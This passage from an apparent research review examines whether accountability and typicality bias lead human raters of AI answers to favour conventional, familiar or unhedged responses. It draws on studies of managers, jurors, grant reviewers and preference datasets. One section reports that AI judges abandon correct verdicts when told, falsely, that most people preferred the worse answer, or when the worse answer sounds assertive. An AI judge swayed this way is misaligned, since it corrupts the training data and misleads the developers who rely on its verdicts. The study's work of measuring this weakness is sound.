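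The examples also show that managers were protecting themselves from different things. The largest group, 35%, involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates. One manager kept a senior staff member who was clearly harming the team because moving them would have meant a confrontation, and some services then stalled for 16 months. Another 19% involved pressure from superiors. One manager hired an internal applicant because the bosses wanted it, despite being fairly confident that an outside applicant would do a better job. This manager is like a rater who gives the grade her reviewer wants, but the first mainly wanted to avoid an unpleasant conversation. The average of 2.5 therefore includes many decisions that had little to do with having to justify a choice.

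Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their teams treated mistakes as something to learn from and did not look for someone to blame. The correlation was −0.31, so differences in how teams handled failure account for about 10% of the variation in defensive decisions. Each manager answered both questions, so an unhappy manager may have given gloomy answers to both. The survey also doesn't help test the prediction that people with secure reputations herd less. The article's text reports that more experienced managers made fewer defensive decisions, but the sign in its regression table implies the opposite unless the researchers coded experience in reverse.

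Only some managers took part. Each level of the hierarchy had to forward the invitation to the next, and the researchers estimate that 1,500 to 2,700 people received it. They think bosses who feared the results didn't pass it on, which would make 2.5 an underestimate. But managers frustrated by a defensive culture may have been keener to answer, which would make it an overestimate.

A later experiment gives better evidence about what causes defensive decisions. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, gave imagined scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers made more defensive decisions when people on the team did not feel safe speaking up or admitting mistakes and the leader also did not seem genuine. A leader who seemed genuine made up for an unsafe team, though managers may behave differently in real situations. The researchers estimated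 that defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8% of its annual revenue, but this is a first estimate from a tool they developed themselves. If the result applies to rating firms, a reviewer whom raters trust could partly make up for a firm that punishes mistakes.

Defensive decisions are not always cautious. Artinger and colleagues note that following the crowd can lead investors to take too much risk. Similarly, a rater's defensive choice could be a bold, confident answer if other raters tend to prefer such answers.

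### Advertising staff and the people they answer to

The managers in the survey reported past decisions, but the professionals in Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) made new ones, in a simulated meeting to review an advertising agency's draft advertisements. The participants came from several agencies and included staff who handled clients' accounts or did research, and creative staff, who write and design the advertisements. They first judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how useful the data were and whether the participants expected to be accountable for their predictions.

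Account and research staff who were accountable for their decisions gave the research more weight than colleagues who weren't, while accountable creative staff gave it less. Brown's explanation is that staff who expect to justify themselves rely more on the method their own supervisors prefer. Supervisors in account and research departments like numbers, and those in creative departments like empathy and personal judgement.

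This could make colleagues disagree in a meeting even if they start with the same opinion and the same data. Suppose an account manager and a copywriter both privately give an advertisement 8 out of 10, and the research suggests 4. If both give the two figures equal weight, they both predict 6. If accountability makes the account manager put 70% of the weight on the research and the copywriter 30%, they predict 5.2 and 6.8.

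Raters could differ in the same way. A rater who must justify choices to software engineers may find an answer that includes a test result easiest to defend, while one who must justify them to editors may prefer an answer that reads well. If a developer used both groups, its preference data would contain two different biases, which might partly cancel out.

Brown's account of departmental loyalty fits the results, but so does a more innocent one. Copywriters may be good at judging advertisements by instinct and poor at reading research reports, and someone who expects to answer for a prediction might sensibly rely on her best skill. Accountability also clearly helped when the research data were not very informative. Accountable staff then relied more on their own judgement, whereas Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students let useless facts sway them. But accountability also made the advertising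 staff more confident in their predictions, whether or not those predictions were accurate. A rater who reacted this way would choose "much better" more often, including when she was wrong.

### How jurors see a doctor who disagrees with an AI system

The blame calculation in the theory section assumed that a wrong unusual choice attracts more blame than a wrong conventional one. Experiments on medical negligence have measured something close to this difference in blame. In Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the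 patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A low rating suggests that they would hold the doctor liable.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and added two German groups. One of the German groups consisted of doctors, because the opinions of court-appointed medical experts usually carry the most weight in such cases in Germany. The table shows the average ratings.

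| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | US adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI system recommended | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI system recommended | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the recommendation | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
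| Gave the unusual dose, against the recommendation | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

In the first experiment, giving the standard dose raised the rating by about 0.7 points and following the AI system raised it by about 1.2. In the later American sample the gains were smaller, at 0.3 and 0.4. German doctors gave ratings about half a point higher for following the system, and their preference for the standard dose was too small to be statistically significant. German adults were the only group whose ratings depended more on the standard dose than on the AI recommendation.

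A doctor who is wrong alone gets the most blame, as in the model of reputational herding, and a doctor whose choice matches an AI system's advice may not count as alone. If the system recommends the standard dose, a doctor who overrules it and is wrong has departed from both standard practice and the system's advice. If it recommends the unusual dose, choosing the standard one gives her little or no extra protection. In the first experiment, people rated following the unusual advice as slightly more reasonable than rejecting it, and in all three later samples the two ratings were statistically equivalent.

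These ratings also give a rough estimate of how unequal the blame is, if we treat the distance between a rating and the maximum of 7 as blame. When the AI system recommends the standard dose, the blame for overruling it is about 2.5 times the blame for following it in the first experiment, and about 1.5 times in the later American one. In the earlier calculation, where exactly one option is right, a doctor who only wanted to avoid blame would need to be about 72% sure of the unusual dose before choosing it with the first ratio, and 59% sure with the second. A seven-point rating of reasonableness is not a measure of damages, so these figures are loose, but the ratio of three used earlier seems to be at the high end.

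The participants may have been judging sensibly. The standard dose usually works and regulators had approved the AI system, so a doctor who goes against both has probably made a mistake. Participants also knew that the patient had been harmed, so they never judged a doctor whose unusual choice had succeeded. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's risk depends on the chance of harm as well as the chance of blame if harm occurs. A doctor who is nearly certain that the standard dose will hurt her patient is safer giving the nonstandard one, even if jurors would disapprove of it.

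These participants read only a short story, whereas real juries would hear from experts on both sides. The first experiment also excluded about a third of the people who completed it because they failed comprehension checks, although including them did not change the results.

Similar experiments found that people also blame radiologists, who interpret medical scans, for disagreeing with AI. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. The lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, thinks this could leave a radiologist worse off than having no AI system. One possible explanation, published in the medical trade publication AJMC (2026), is that patients expect too much of AI.

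Mock jurors who learned an AI system's error rates tended to find the radiologist less culpable, according to an earlier experiment cited in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants. The follow-up tested the radiologist's own behaviour. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that the way a hospital fits AI into a radiologist's routine also affects how jurors see liability. A rating firm whose reviewers compare raters' choices with those of an AI model could likewise tell the reviewers how often that model is wrong. Otherwise they may treat every disagreement as the rater's mistake.

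### Doctors who worry about leaving a record

Jurors' views matter for this question only if doctors expect them and act on them, and interviews suggest that some do. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten doctors. One said that keeping to the hospital's guidelines "protects you from liability". Two described asking specialists in other fields before prescribing, partly to protect themselves. Three worried about how AI might change how they manage legal risk, and one of these wondered whether a record of accepting or rejecting an AI system's recommendation could be used against them.

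In the 2026 paper *It's still 100% on me*, doctors feared that ticking a box or writing a comment to improve the system's recommendations might count as medical documentation, which a court could compare with professional standards. They said this uncertainty would lead them to avoid using the system's recommendations.

A doctor who corrects an AI system's recommendation is doing nearly the same job as a rater, and her corrections could become training data. But a paid rater usually has to choose, while a doctor who fears blame might say nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 doctors see an unusual recommendation, and 60 think it is right and 40 think it is wrong. If half of those who agree don't record their view, and everyone who disagrees does, the developer sees 30 votes for the recommendation and 40 against, even though most of the doctors think it is right and none of them gave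 a false opinion. The bias could also go the other way, because the doctors in the interviews feared recording disagreement as well as agreement.

The interviews can't show how often doctors give up better treatment to protect themselves, because following the guidelines is usually both good medicine and good protection. They also took place before most courts had dealt with liability cases involving AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that a doctor could be liable for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting right advice. It cites an opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The opinion article recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that they give a better reason than that the system produced it.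 This is sensible if courts read the reasons fairly, but some of the interviewed doctors saw any such record as a danger.

### Reviewers who score unusual research

Scientists who review grant applications do work closer to that of AI raters than the professionals discussed so far, none of whom had to choose between answers written by someone else. Grant reviewers read other people's ideas, some of them unusual, and score each one.

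In Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues' *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), 142 researchers at an American medical school reviewed 150 proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system. Each reviewer rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them, and applicants did not know who had reviewed theirs.

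The researchers measured novelty with the standard subject headings that librarians use to index medical articles. A typical proposal had about 12 headings, which make 66 pairs. A proposal counted as more novel if more of its pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. The researchers ranked the proposals by novelty and compared the ranks with the scores. They used 689 reviews of proposals from the medical school's own university, for which they had details of the applicants' earlier work.

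After adjusting for the topic, the applicant's publications and citations, and features such as length, the researchers found that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, roughly one standard deviation of all the scores. But a straight line fits these data badly. Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the overall fall came from the most novel fifth. So the reviewers liked some originality but marked down proposals that had a lot of it. If raters behave the same way, an answer with one fresh point might beat a wholly conventional one, while an answer that rejects the usual view altogether might lose.

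Reviewers gave novel ideas low scores even though neither the applicants nor the other reviewers could blame anyone for a score, so people can mark down unusual ideas without facing personal blame. The researchers did not compare accountable reviewers with others, so the study doesn't show what accountability would add. If raters also have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text, they would choose conventional answers whether or not anyone reviewed their choices.

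The study can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. Nobody knew which projects would have succeeded, and an untried combination of topics may be a bad one. Boudreau and colleagues think it more likely that experts misunderstand ideas that fall outside what they know. They found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests. For example, if reviewers had been marking down competitors, novel proposals close to the reviewers' own research should have suffered most, but those proposals did not.

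Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about a point between the closest and the farthest. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more flaws. The effect of expertise is better established than the effect of novelty, because the researchers assigned reviewers to proposals at random but could not assign novelty. Specialists' strictness could help a correct but unusual answer, because a specialist will also see what is wrong with the conventional one. The former nurse, for example, may spot an outdated treatment that other raters would accept as standard practice.

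Averaging reviewers' scores may cause some conservatism even if no reviewer is cautious. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that funding agencies typically rely on a simple average, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores. A proposal that gets 10, 9, 4 and 3 averages 6.5 and loses to one that gets four 7s, even though two reviewers thought it outstanding. But this can't explain the results at the medical school, where reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, and the whole range of scores for novel proposals was lower.

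Later experiments in two grant competitions, involving 369 reviewers, tested how reviewers respond to one another's scores. Researchers showed some reviewers scores higher than their own and showed others lower ones. The lower scores had more influence than higher scores that differed by a similar amount. Reviewers who saw neutral or higher scores wrote shorter comments and paid more attention to being consistent with the others. The researchers concluded, in a passage the management writer Michael Roberto quotes on his blog, that reviewers worry more about backing a bad project than about missing a good one.

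That could be a bias, or it could be a reasonable policy for someone spending public money. Tetlock and Mellers explain the difference with three imaginary analysts who are equally good at recognising countries that are secretly building nuclear weapons, but who need different amounts of evidence before raising the alarm. As a result, one misses more real cases and another raises more false alarms. Accountability could make an analyst more cautious without making her any worse at reading the evidence. Likewise, a rater may know that Mercury is probably right but want more proof before she says so. Her employer could then change her choices just by telling her how sure she needs to be.

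## Records of human ratings: what raters reward in AI answers

Some developers publish the preference data they train on, so researchers can study raters' habits directly instead of inferring them from grant reviewers or doctors. If raters usually play safe, hedged and familiar answers should win more often than plain and unusual ones. In the public data, familiar-sounding text did win more often than unusual text, but hedged answers lost slightly more often than plain ones. Developers rarely describe how they supervised the raters, though, so these results give a baseline but can't show how a reviewer changes raters' choices.

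### Hedged answers lose slightly

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four public datasets for phrases that express uncertainty, such as "I think it's", or confidence, such as "I'm 100% certain". Phrases of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In pairwise comparisons, raters preferred hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. They also chose plain answers slightly more often than confident ones.

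This is evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that raters prefer cautious answers because nobody can blame them for choosing one. But the effect is small. If 9% means a gap of nine percentage points, raters would still choose a hedged answer over a plain one about 45 times in 100. The evidence is also old, since the AI systems in the study date from 2023. One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so some of its choices may not have come from people.

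Raters could have good reason to mark hedges down, because a hedged answer leaves the reader with more work and so may be less helpful. In another part of the study, 25 people saw the opening words of an AI system's answers to hard questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of the confident openings and about as many of the plain ones, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones.

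Hedged answers may also be less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues made nine AI systems state their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the confident answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. The researchers did not match the answers in the preference datasets for correctness, so some of the raters' dislike of hedges may be a dislike of wrong answers.

The researchers also tested a public reward model trained on these datasets. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the 5.89 gap between plain and uncertain statements would mean that raters prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. The raters' actual preference corresponds to a gap of at most 0.2. The test may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers scored openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them,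 which raters would not normally see. Still, a reward model can apparently penalise hedges much more heavily than the raters did.

The AI systems fit this pattern. Zhou and colleagues compared several GPT-3 models and found that the original model and the one trained only to imitate example answers used more uncertain phrases than confident ones, while the model trained with RLHF used more confident phrases.

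Raters who dislike hedges could still end up favouring conventional answers, because a system will usually state a familiar answer plainly and hedge an unusual one. A rater who marked down "It's probably Mercury" for the word "probably" would have chosen Venus without intending to play safe.

### AI judges and confident answers

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges in place of human raters, so the judges' preferences can enter the training data too. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges, including seven reward models, on pairs of answers from HelpSteer3. They counted a verdict as correct if it agreed with the human raters.

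In one test, the researchers had an AI model rewrite each pair to make the better answer sound less assertive and the worse one more assertive. They kept 351 pairs in which a stronger model still agreed with the original human verdict. In another test, they left both answers unchanged and added a statement that most people favoured the worse one. The table shows how often judges abandoned a correct verdict after these changes.

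| Judge | Worse answer sounds more assertive | Claim that most people favour the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% | 22.6% |
| Prometheus 7B, trained for judging | 68.4% | 25.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama), a reward model | 6.3% | not applicable |
| GRM-Llama3, a reward model | 28.1% | not applicable |

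The better general-purpose models changed their verdicts for an assertive tone about one time in ten or less, so this weakness has shrunk since GPT-3.5. Some of the changes probably happened because the verdicts are unstable, not because of the tone. Across all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of about 2% of its verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times. None of these judges is among the strongest models available now.

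The false claim that a majority preferred an answer swayed three of the four newer general-purpose models more than the assertive tone did. An AI judge has no career to protect, so reputation can't explain this. It looks more like herding in which someone treats other people's opinions as evidence. Following the majority could be sensible if it were real, but here the claim always favoured the worse answer. A developer who showed an AI judge how earlier raters had voted could therefore make it harder to correct a mistake that most of them shared.

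### Familiar text wins more often

AI systems often give nearly the same answer every time they are asked the same question, which researchers call mode collapse. For example, a system asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke about a mugging each time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of this to typicality bias. They argue that people tend to like familiar text more and question it less because it is easier to process.

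To measure familiarity, the researchers used a base model, an AI model trained only to predict text and not yet trained on ratings. Text to which the base model gives a high probability resembles a lot of what people have written. They then modelled the score behind raters' choices as the answer's true quality plus a weight, α, times the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives the answer. If α is above zero, raters prefer the more typical of two equally good answers.

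The best evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The measure of this preference, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival (a moderately large difference) was rated more helpful about 59% of the time instead of 50%.

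The result persisted when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness. But they don't report how large a difference in correctness a given amount of familiarity could outweigh. The matched pairs show that raters can favour the more familiar of two answers they consider equally correct, but not how often they choose a familiar wrong answer over an unusual correct one.

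The correctness scores are also the raters' own opinions. A rater who believes that Venus is the closest planet will score the Venus answer high for correctness, and the analysis will treat that score as accurate. Familiarity may therefore have made raters misjudge some facts without affecting the estimate of α.

The same numbers have a less worrying interpretation. Base models also give a low probability to text that is garbled, incoherent or off topic, and raters are right to find such text less helpful. Matching the pairs for correctness controls for only one kind of quality, so the less probable of two equally correct answers may still be badly organised.

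The other test in *Verbalized Sampling* has the same problem and doesn't control for correctness. Across four datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 52% to 62% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 52% to 56%, in a dataset of summaries that people had compared, and was 58% to 60% in one that GPT-4 had labelled. GPT-4's choices also favoured probable text, so this preference isn't limited to human raters or to raters who fear a reviewer.

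If the bias is real, it is most harmful to answers that a system was already unlikely to give. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that a system initially says Venus nine times out of ten and Mercury once. Typicality alone gives Venus a lead of 0.5 × ln 9, or 1.10 points, the same lead that a 75% majority of raters produced in the earlier calculation. If raters saw no difference in quality, training with β = 1 would raise the share of Venus answers from 90% to 96%. (The value of α here is invented. The estimates from HelpSteer use the average probability of each token, meaning a word or part of a word, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.)

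A user who wants a less conventional answer may still be able to get it by asking the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. When researchers did this, the models' creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. In one test the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. It works better with more capable models.

### Other reasons why answers grow alike

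Trained systems could give similar answers even if the raters had no bias. Before using preference data, developers usually train a system to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. If the examples are all similar, the system's answers will be too.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared stories by base models and by the instruction-trained versions of the same models. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the reverse was true after instruction training. In the researchers' own training runs, which did not use raters' preferences, models that learned the example answers more closely became less varied, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

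In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) gave four models questions from large social surveys and measured how often two answers from the same model matched. For three models, the typical rate was 1.6 to 2.9 times the rate for two human respondents. After enough supervised fine-tuning on real survey responses, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and others less, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

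The two results are compatible because in both cases the models became about as varied as the examples they learned from. Thousands of survey respondents disagree a great deal, while the example answers that developers write for chat systems tend to be similar.

Other evidence still points to the preference stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier work by Liu, which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and that direct preference optimisation, which trains the system on the raters' choices without a separate reward model, reduced it. After direct preference optimisation, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Uniform answers are good on such a test if they are right, so the figure doesn't measure how many conventional mistakes survived.

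Skobelev and colleagues describe research in which RLHF reduced the variety of summaries but did not meaningfully change the variety of responses to general instructions. They also cite work showing that some families of models lose the most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during preference training. Their own theory is about errors caused by too little training data, and they accept that a bias in the preferences would remain however much data developers collected.

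Typicality bias is therefore probably one of several causes of uniform answers. Conventional answers from an AI system are weak evidence about its raters, because the example answers alone could have produced them.

### Whether training gives AI judges the same taste

If training on preference data leads a model to write familiar text, it might also lead the model to reward familiar text when judging other models. Typicality bias would then reinforce itself as each generation of judges passed it to the next. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They used versions of each model from successive stages of training, both to write very short stories and to judge stories by the other family.

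The models' stories became more predictable after training. They were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr, as measured with a base model from the other family. Nearly all of this change came with supervised fine-tuning, and preference training did not add to it.

The models hardly changed as judges. The researchers asked them which of two stories was better, and no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point. This estimate is rough because there were only ten story prompts, and an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most is consistent with the data. The OLMo-2 base model already leaned slightly towards predictable stories, so a judge may get some of this preference from ordinary text.

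When the researchers asked which story was more creative, every trained judge failed a basic check that paired a story with a copy whose words were in random order. One Zephyr judge picked the scrambled copy 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", even if the text made no sense. So a developer who wanted to protect unusual answers couldn't safely rely on a small judge asked to reward originality.

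These models are tiny by current standards, and short stories have no correct answer. The pairs also compared stories from different stages of training, so the researchers could not separate a preference for predictable text from a preference for stories from more or less trained models.

They tried to fix this by making predictable and unpredictable stories with the same model, but ran into a difficulty that also affects the human data, because both methods of making stories less predictable also made some of them worse. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, such as a river that had not existed for centuries and was missing from a map. Preferring the familiar text in those pairs was good judgement. Any test of typicality bias therefore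 needs unusual answers that someone has independently checked for quality, which is easier for questions like the one about Venus and Mercury than for stories.

### Ratings without a settled preference

Reason-based choice applies to people who are unsure what they prefer, so it matters how often raters are unsure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of scores that one rater had given to the same or very similar material. They found 683 such pairs in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale. In 136 pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

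In 44 of these cases, the rater gave different scores to the same answer to the same question. The researchers attributed 25 to non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no real opinion and gave a score because the task required one. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases show which kinds of rating are unstable but not how common instability is.

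One constructed preference concerns an AI system's neutral reply to someone who asked whether Kanye West was a good role model. The same rater scored the reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers think the score depended on whether the rater saw the reply as balanced or evasive at the time.

A rater who finds a neutral reply balanced one day and evasive another could easily be swayed either way by what she knows of her reviewer's preferences. The PRISM ratings can't show whether this happens.

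Inconsistent ratings don't necessarily average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes ratings in one direction. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since a rater who gives nearly every request the top score has little room to be inconsistent.

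The same side effect would make consistency a poor test of whether raters habitually play safe. A rater who always picks the conventional answer will give the same verdict every time she sees a pair, while one who weighs each case may sometimes change her mind. A firm that kept its most consistent raters could end up with the most conventional ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise a similar limit in their own checks, which can't find raters who misread a term such as "helpful" but apply that misreading consistently.

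### How supervision could show up in the data

None of these researchers compared raters who expected a review with raters who did not, so the habits they found could come from the raters' own tastes, their instructions or their reviewers. HelpSteer3 has no comparison group either, because all of its raters had to justify their choices.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have proposed a way to find effects of working conditions in data that developers already hold. Published preference data normally include the question, the answers and the rater's choice. They often include the time of the choice and sometimes an identifier for the rater. They usually leave out the rater's workload and breaks, the material she had already seen and the other tasks she was doing.

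The researchers think stress may lead raters to reward emotionally validating answers. They propose an audit that would look for choices that drift over a working session, or that shift for many raters at once when a company changes its rules or the mix of topics. The audit would then check whether the shift remains after allowing for the topics, the AI models being compared and any new instructions. If it disappears, the hypothesis is weaker. They have not yet run the audit, so they offer a method but no evidence of an effect.

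A firm could use the same method to look for effects of accountability. If checking ratings makes raters more cautious, they should choose familiar answers more often from about the time the checks begin, and the increase should be largest for the raters whose work the firm checks most often. Tetlock's theory also predicts a slower change, as new raters learn what their reviewers like. If its records identify raters and reviewers, the firm could test whether the choices of raters who share a reviewer become more alike over their first few months, and whether those choices move towards that reviewer's past corrections.

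Detecting such a change takes more data than it might seem, because raters who share a firm, a reviewer and a set of rules tend to make similar choices, so each additional rater provides less new information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200. Even though the correlation between raters in the same group is only 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. If 60% of them chose the familiar answer, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 1,000 independent raters. A five-point rise after 1 June could easily go unnoticed. Following the same raters before and after the change would help, because shared habits that stayed the same would largely cancel out.

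The firm would also have to introduce reviews without changing anything else. Managers often rewrite the guidelines in the same week, and new guidelines alone could move raters towards familiar answers. If one team started reviews in June and another in September, both under the same guidelines, the firm could compare the two teams over the summer. Without a change like this, researchers can't use the records to separate a reviewer's influence from the tastes that raters brought to the job.

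## Experiments that make raters give reasons, and the test still missing

An experimenter can find out how a reviewer affects raters by changing one rule for some of them and comparing their choices with those of the rest. A few researchers have done this on tasks similar to rating AI answers, usually by requiring reasons or attaching extra work to one of the choices.

### A quoted passage for every rating

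For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search query. They collected five judgements of each of 700 pages for every version of the task. In the standard version, a worker picked one of four grades, from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant", with no neutral option. In the second version, the worker also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support the grade. In the table, a judgement is accurate if it matched a trained assessor's verdict on whether the page was relevant.

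| | Grade only | Grade and quoted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Pay per page | 5 cents | 5 cents |

The researchers ignored the passages when they calculated these figures, so the gain came from asking raters for them. They had expected the rule to work in two ways. People who have to find evidence should think harder, and people who know that someone could check their evidence should be less tempted to click at random. The experiment can't separate the first effect, which comes from having to justify a choice, from the second, which comes from accountability.

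The gain was 15 points for a single worker but only six for five workers combined. Combining workers removes much of the random error, so copying passages probably prevented a good deal of carelessness. It may also have changed who did the work. About 415 people worked on each version, but the 8% who judged 20 or more pages supplied roughly half of the judgements. If workers who disliked copying passages left early, those who stayed may have been more careful to begin with. The time figures cover only these experienced workers, and copying passages slowed them down on their first few pages.

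In a third version, four reviewers saw one worker's grade and the passage quoted to support it, then confirmed or changed the grade and explained why. The first worker was right about 78% of the time, and the reviewers raised that to 96% without changing any correct grade to a wrong one. The 96% must be the combined verdict of all four, because adding a single reviewer raised accuracy only to 85%. One worker had marked a page about rescue dogs as definitely irrelevant to someone who wanted to adopt a dog, but had quoted a passage inviting readers to give the dogs a home. The reviewer noticed the contradiction and corrected the grade. These reviewers read the reason along with the grade, which should make them fairer critics if Kramer and colleagues are right about criticism. But the researchers measured how well reviewers fix mistakes, not how expecting a review changes the first worker's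 choice.

The researchers also used the passages to filter judgements. When they dropped those whose passages overlapped little with anyone else's, the accuracy of five combined workers rose from 92% to 96%. They had guessed that workers would tend to quote one of the first plausible passages on the page, so people who had read it properly would end up quoting the same lines. The filter works when the obvious passage leads to the right verdict. But if four raters choose Venus and quote "Earth's nearest neighbour", while a fifth chooses Mercury and quotes the average distances, the filter keeps the four and drops the fifth, just as the HelpSteer3 filter dropped her grade.

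Written reasons can also help a developer judge whether a dissenting rater is right. In an earlier pilot, the workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the official verdicts, and nobody worked out why. The researchers think they could have found out if the official assessors had left reasons. A lone rater's "Response 2 is better" looks like an error on its own, but a developer can check it if she has also written down the average distances.

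### What a check on reasons rewards

Researchers now often require people who compare AI output to give reasons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters had to list what a question required, read both reports in full, reread them side by side, then choose one and write one to three sentences on the main reason. These steps protect against choosing after a skim. But the raters explained their choice after making it, and at that point Tetlock's participants mostly defended what they had already decided.

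Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, went further and checked the reasons. They asked 28 writers from leading creative writing programmes and 516 other graduates to compare passages by human authors and AI systems in a blind test. Everyone had to justify each choice in two or three sentences that cited the text. The researchers flagged graduates for possible exclusion if their reasons were generic, off topic or at odds with their choice. They also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their reasons. The graduates all had a perfect acceptance record on the recruitment site, so they had a reputation to protect.

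A check like this rewards reasons that are specific, relevant and consistent with the choice. A rater who wrongly chose Venus would pass with "Answer 1 correctly names our nearest neighbour and explains it clearly", while "I have a feeling it's Mercury" would look generic despite being right. A rater who chose Mercury after looking up the distances would also pass, so the check favours whichever answer is easier to write about, which for most people is the familiar one. Fiction has no correct answer, but a reader who simply found one passage more moving may learn to praise its metaphors instead.

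Raters still seem to risk less by making an unusual choice when their reasons are checked than when their agreement with others is checked. The graduates in this study agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance when they compared human writing with writing from ordinary AI systems, and the exclusion rules didn't penalise them for it. By contrast, the vendor that collected *HelpSteer2* (2024) put every annotation through at least two human reviews and removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. A rater who knew about that rule would have a reason to guess what her colleagues would say.

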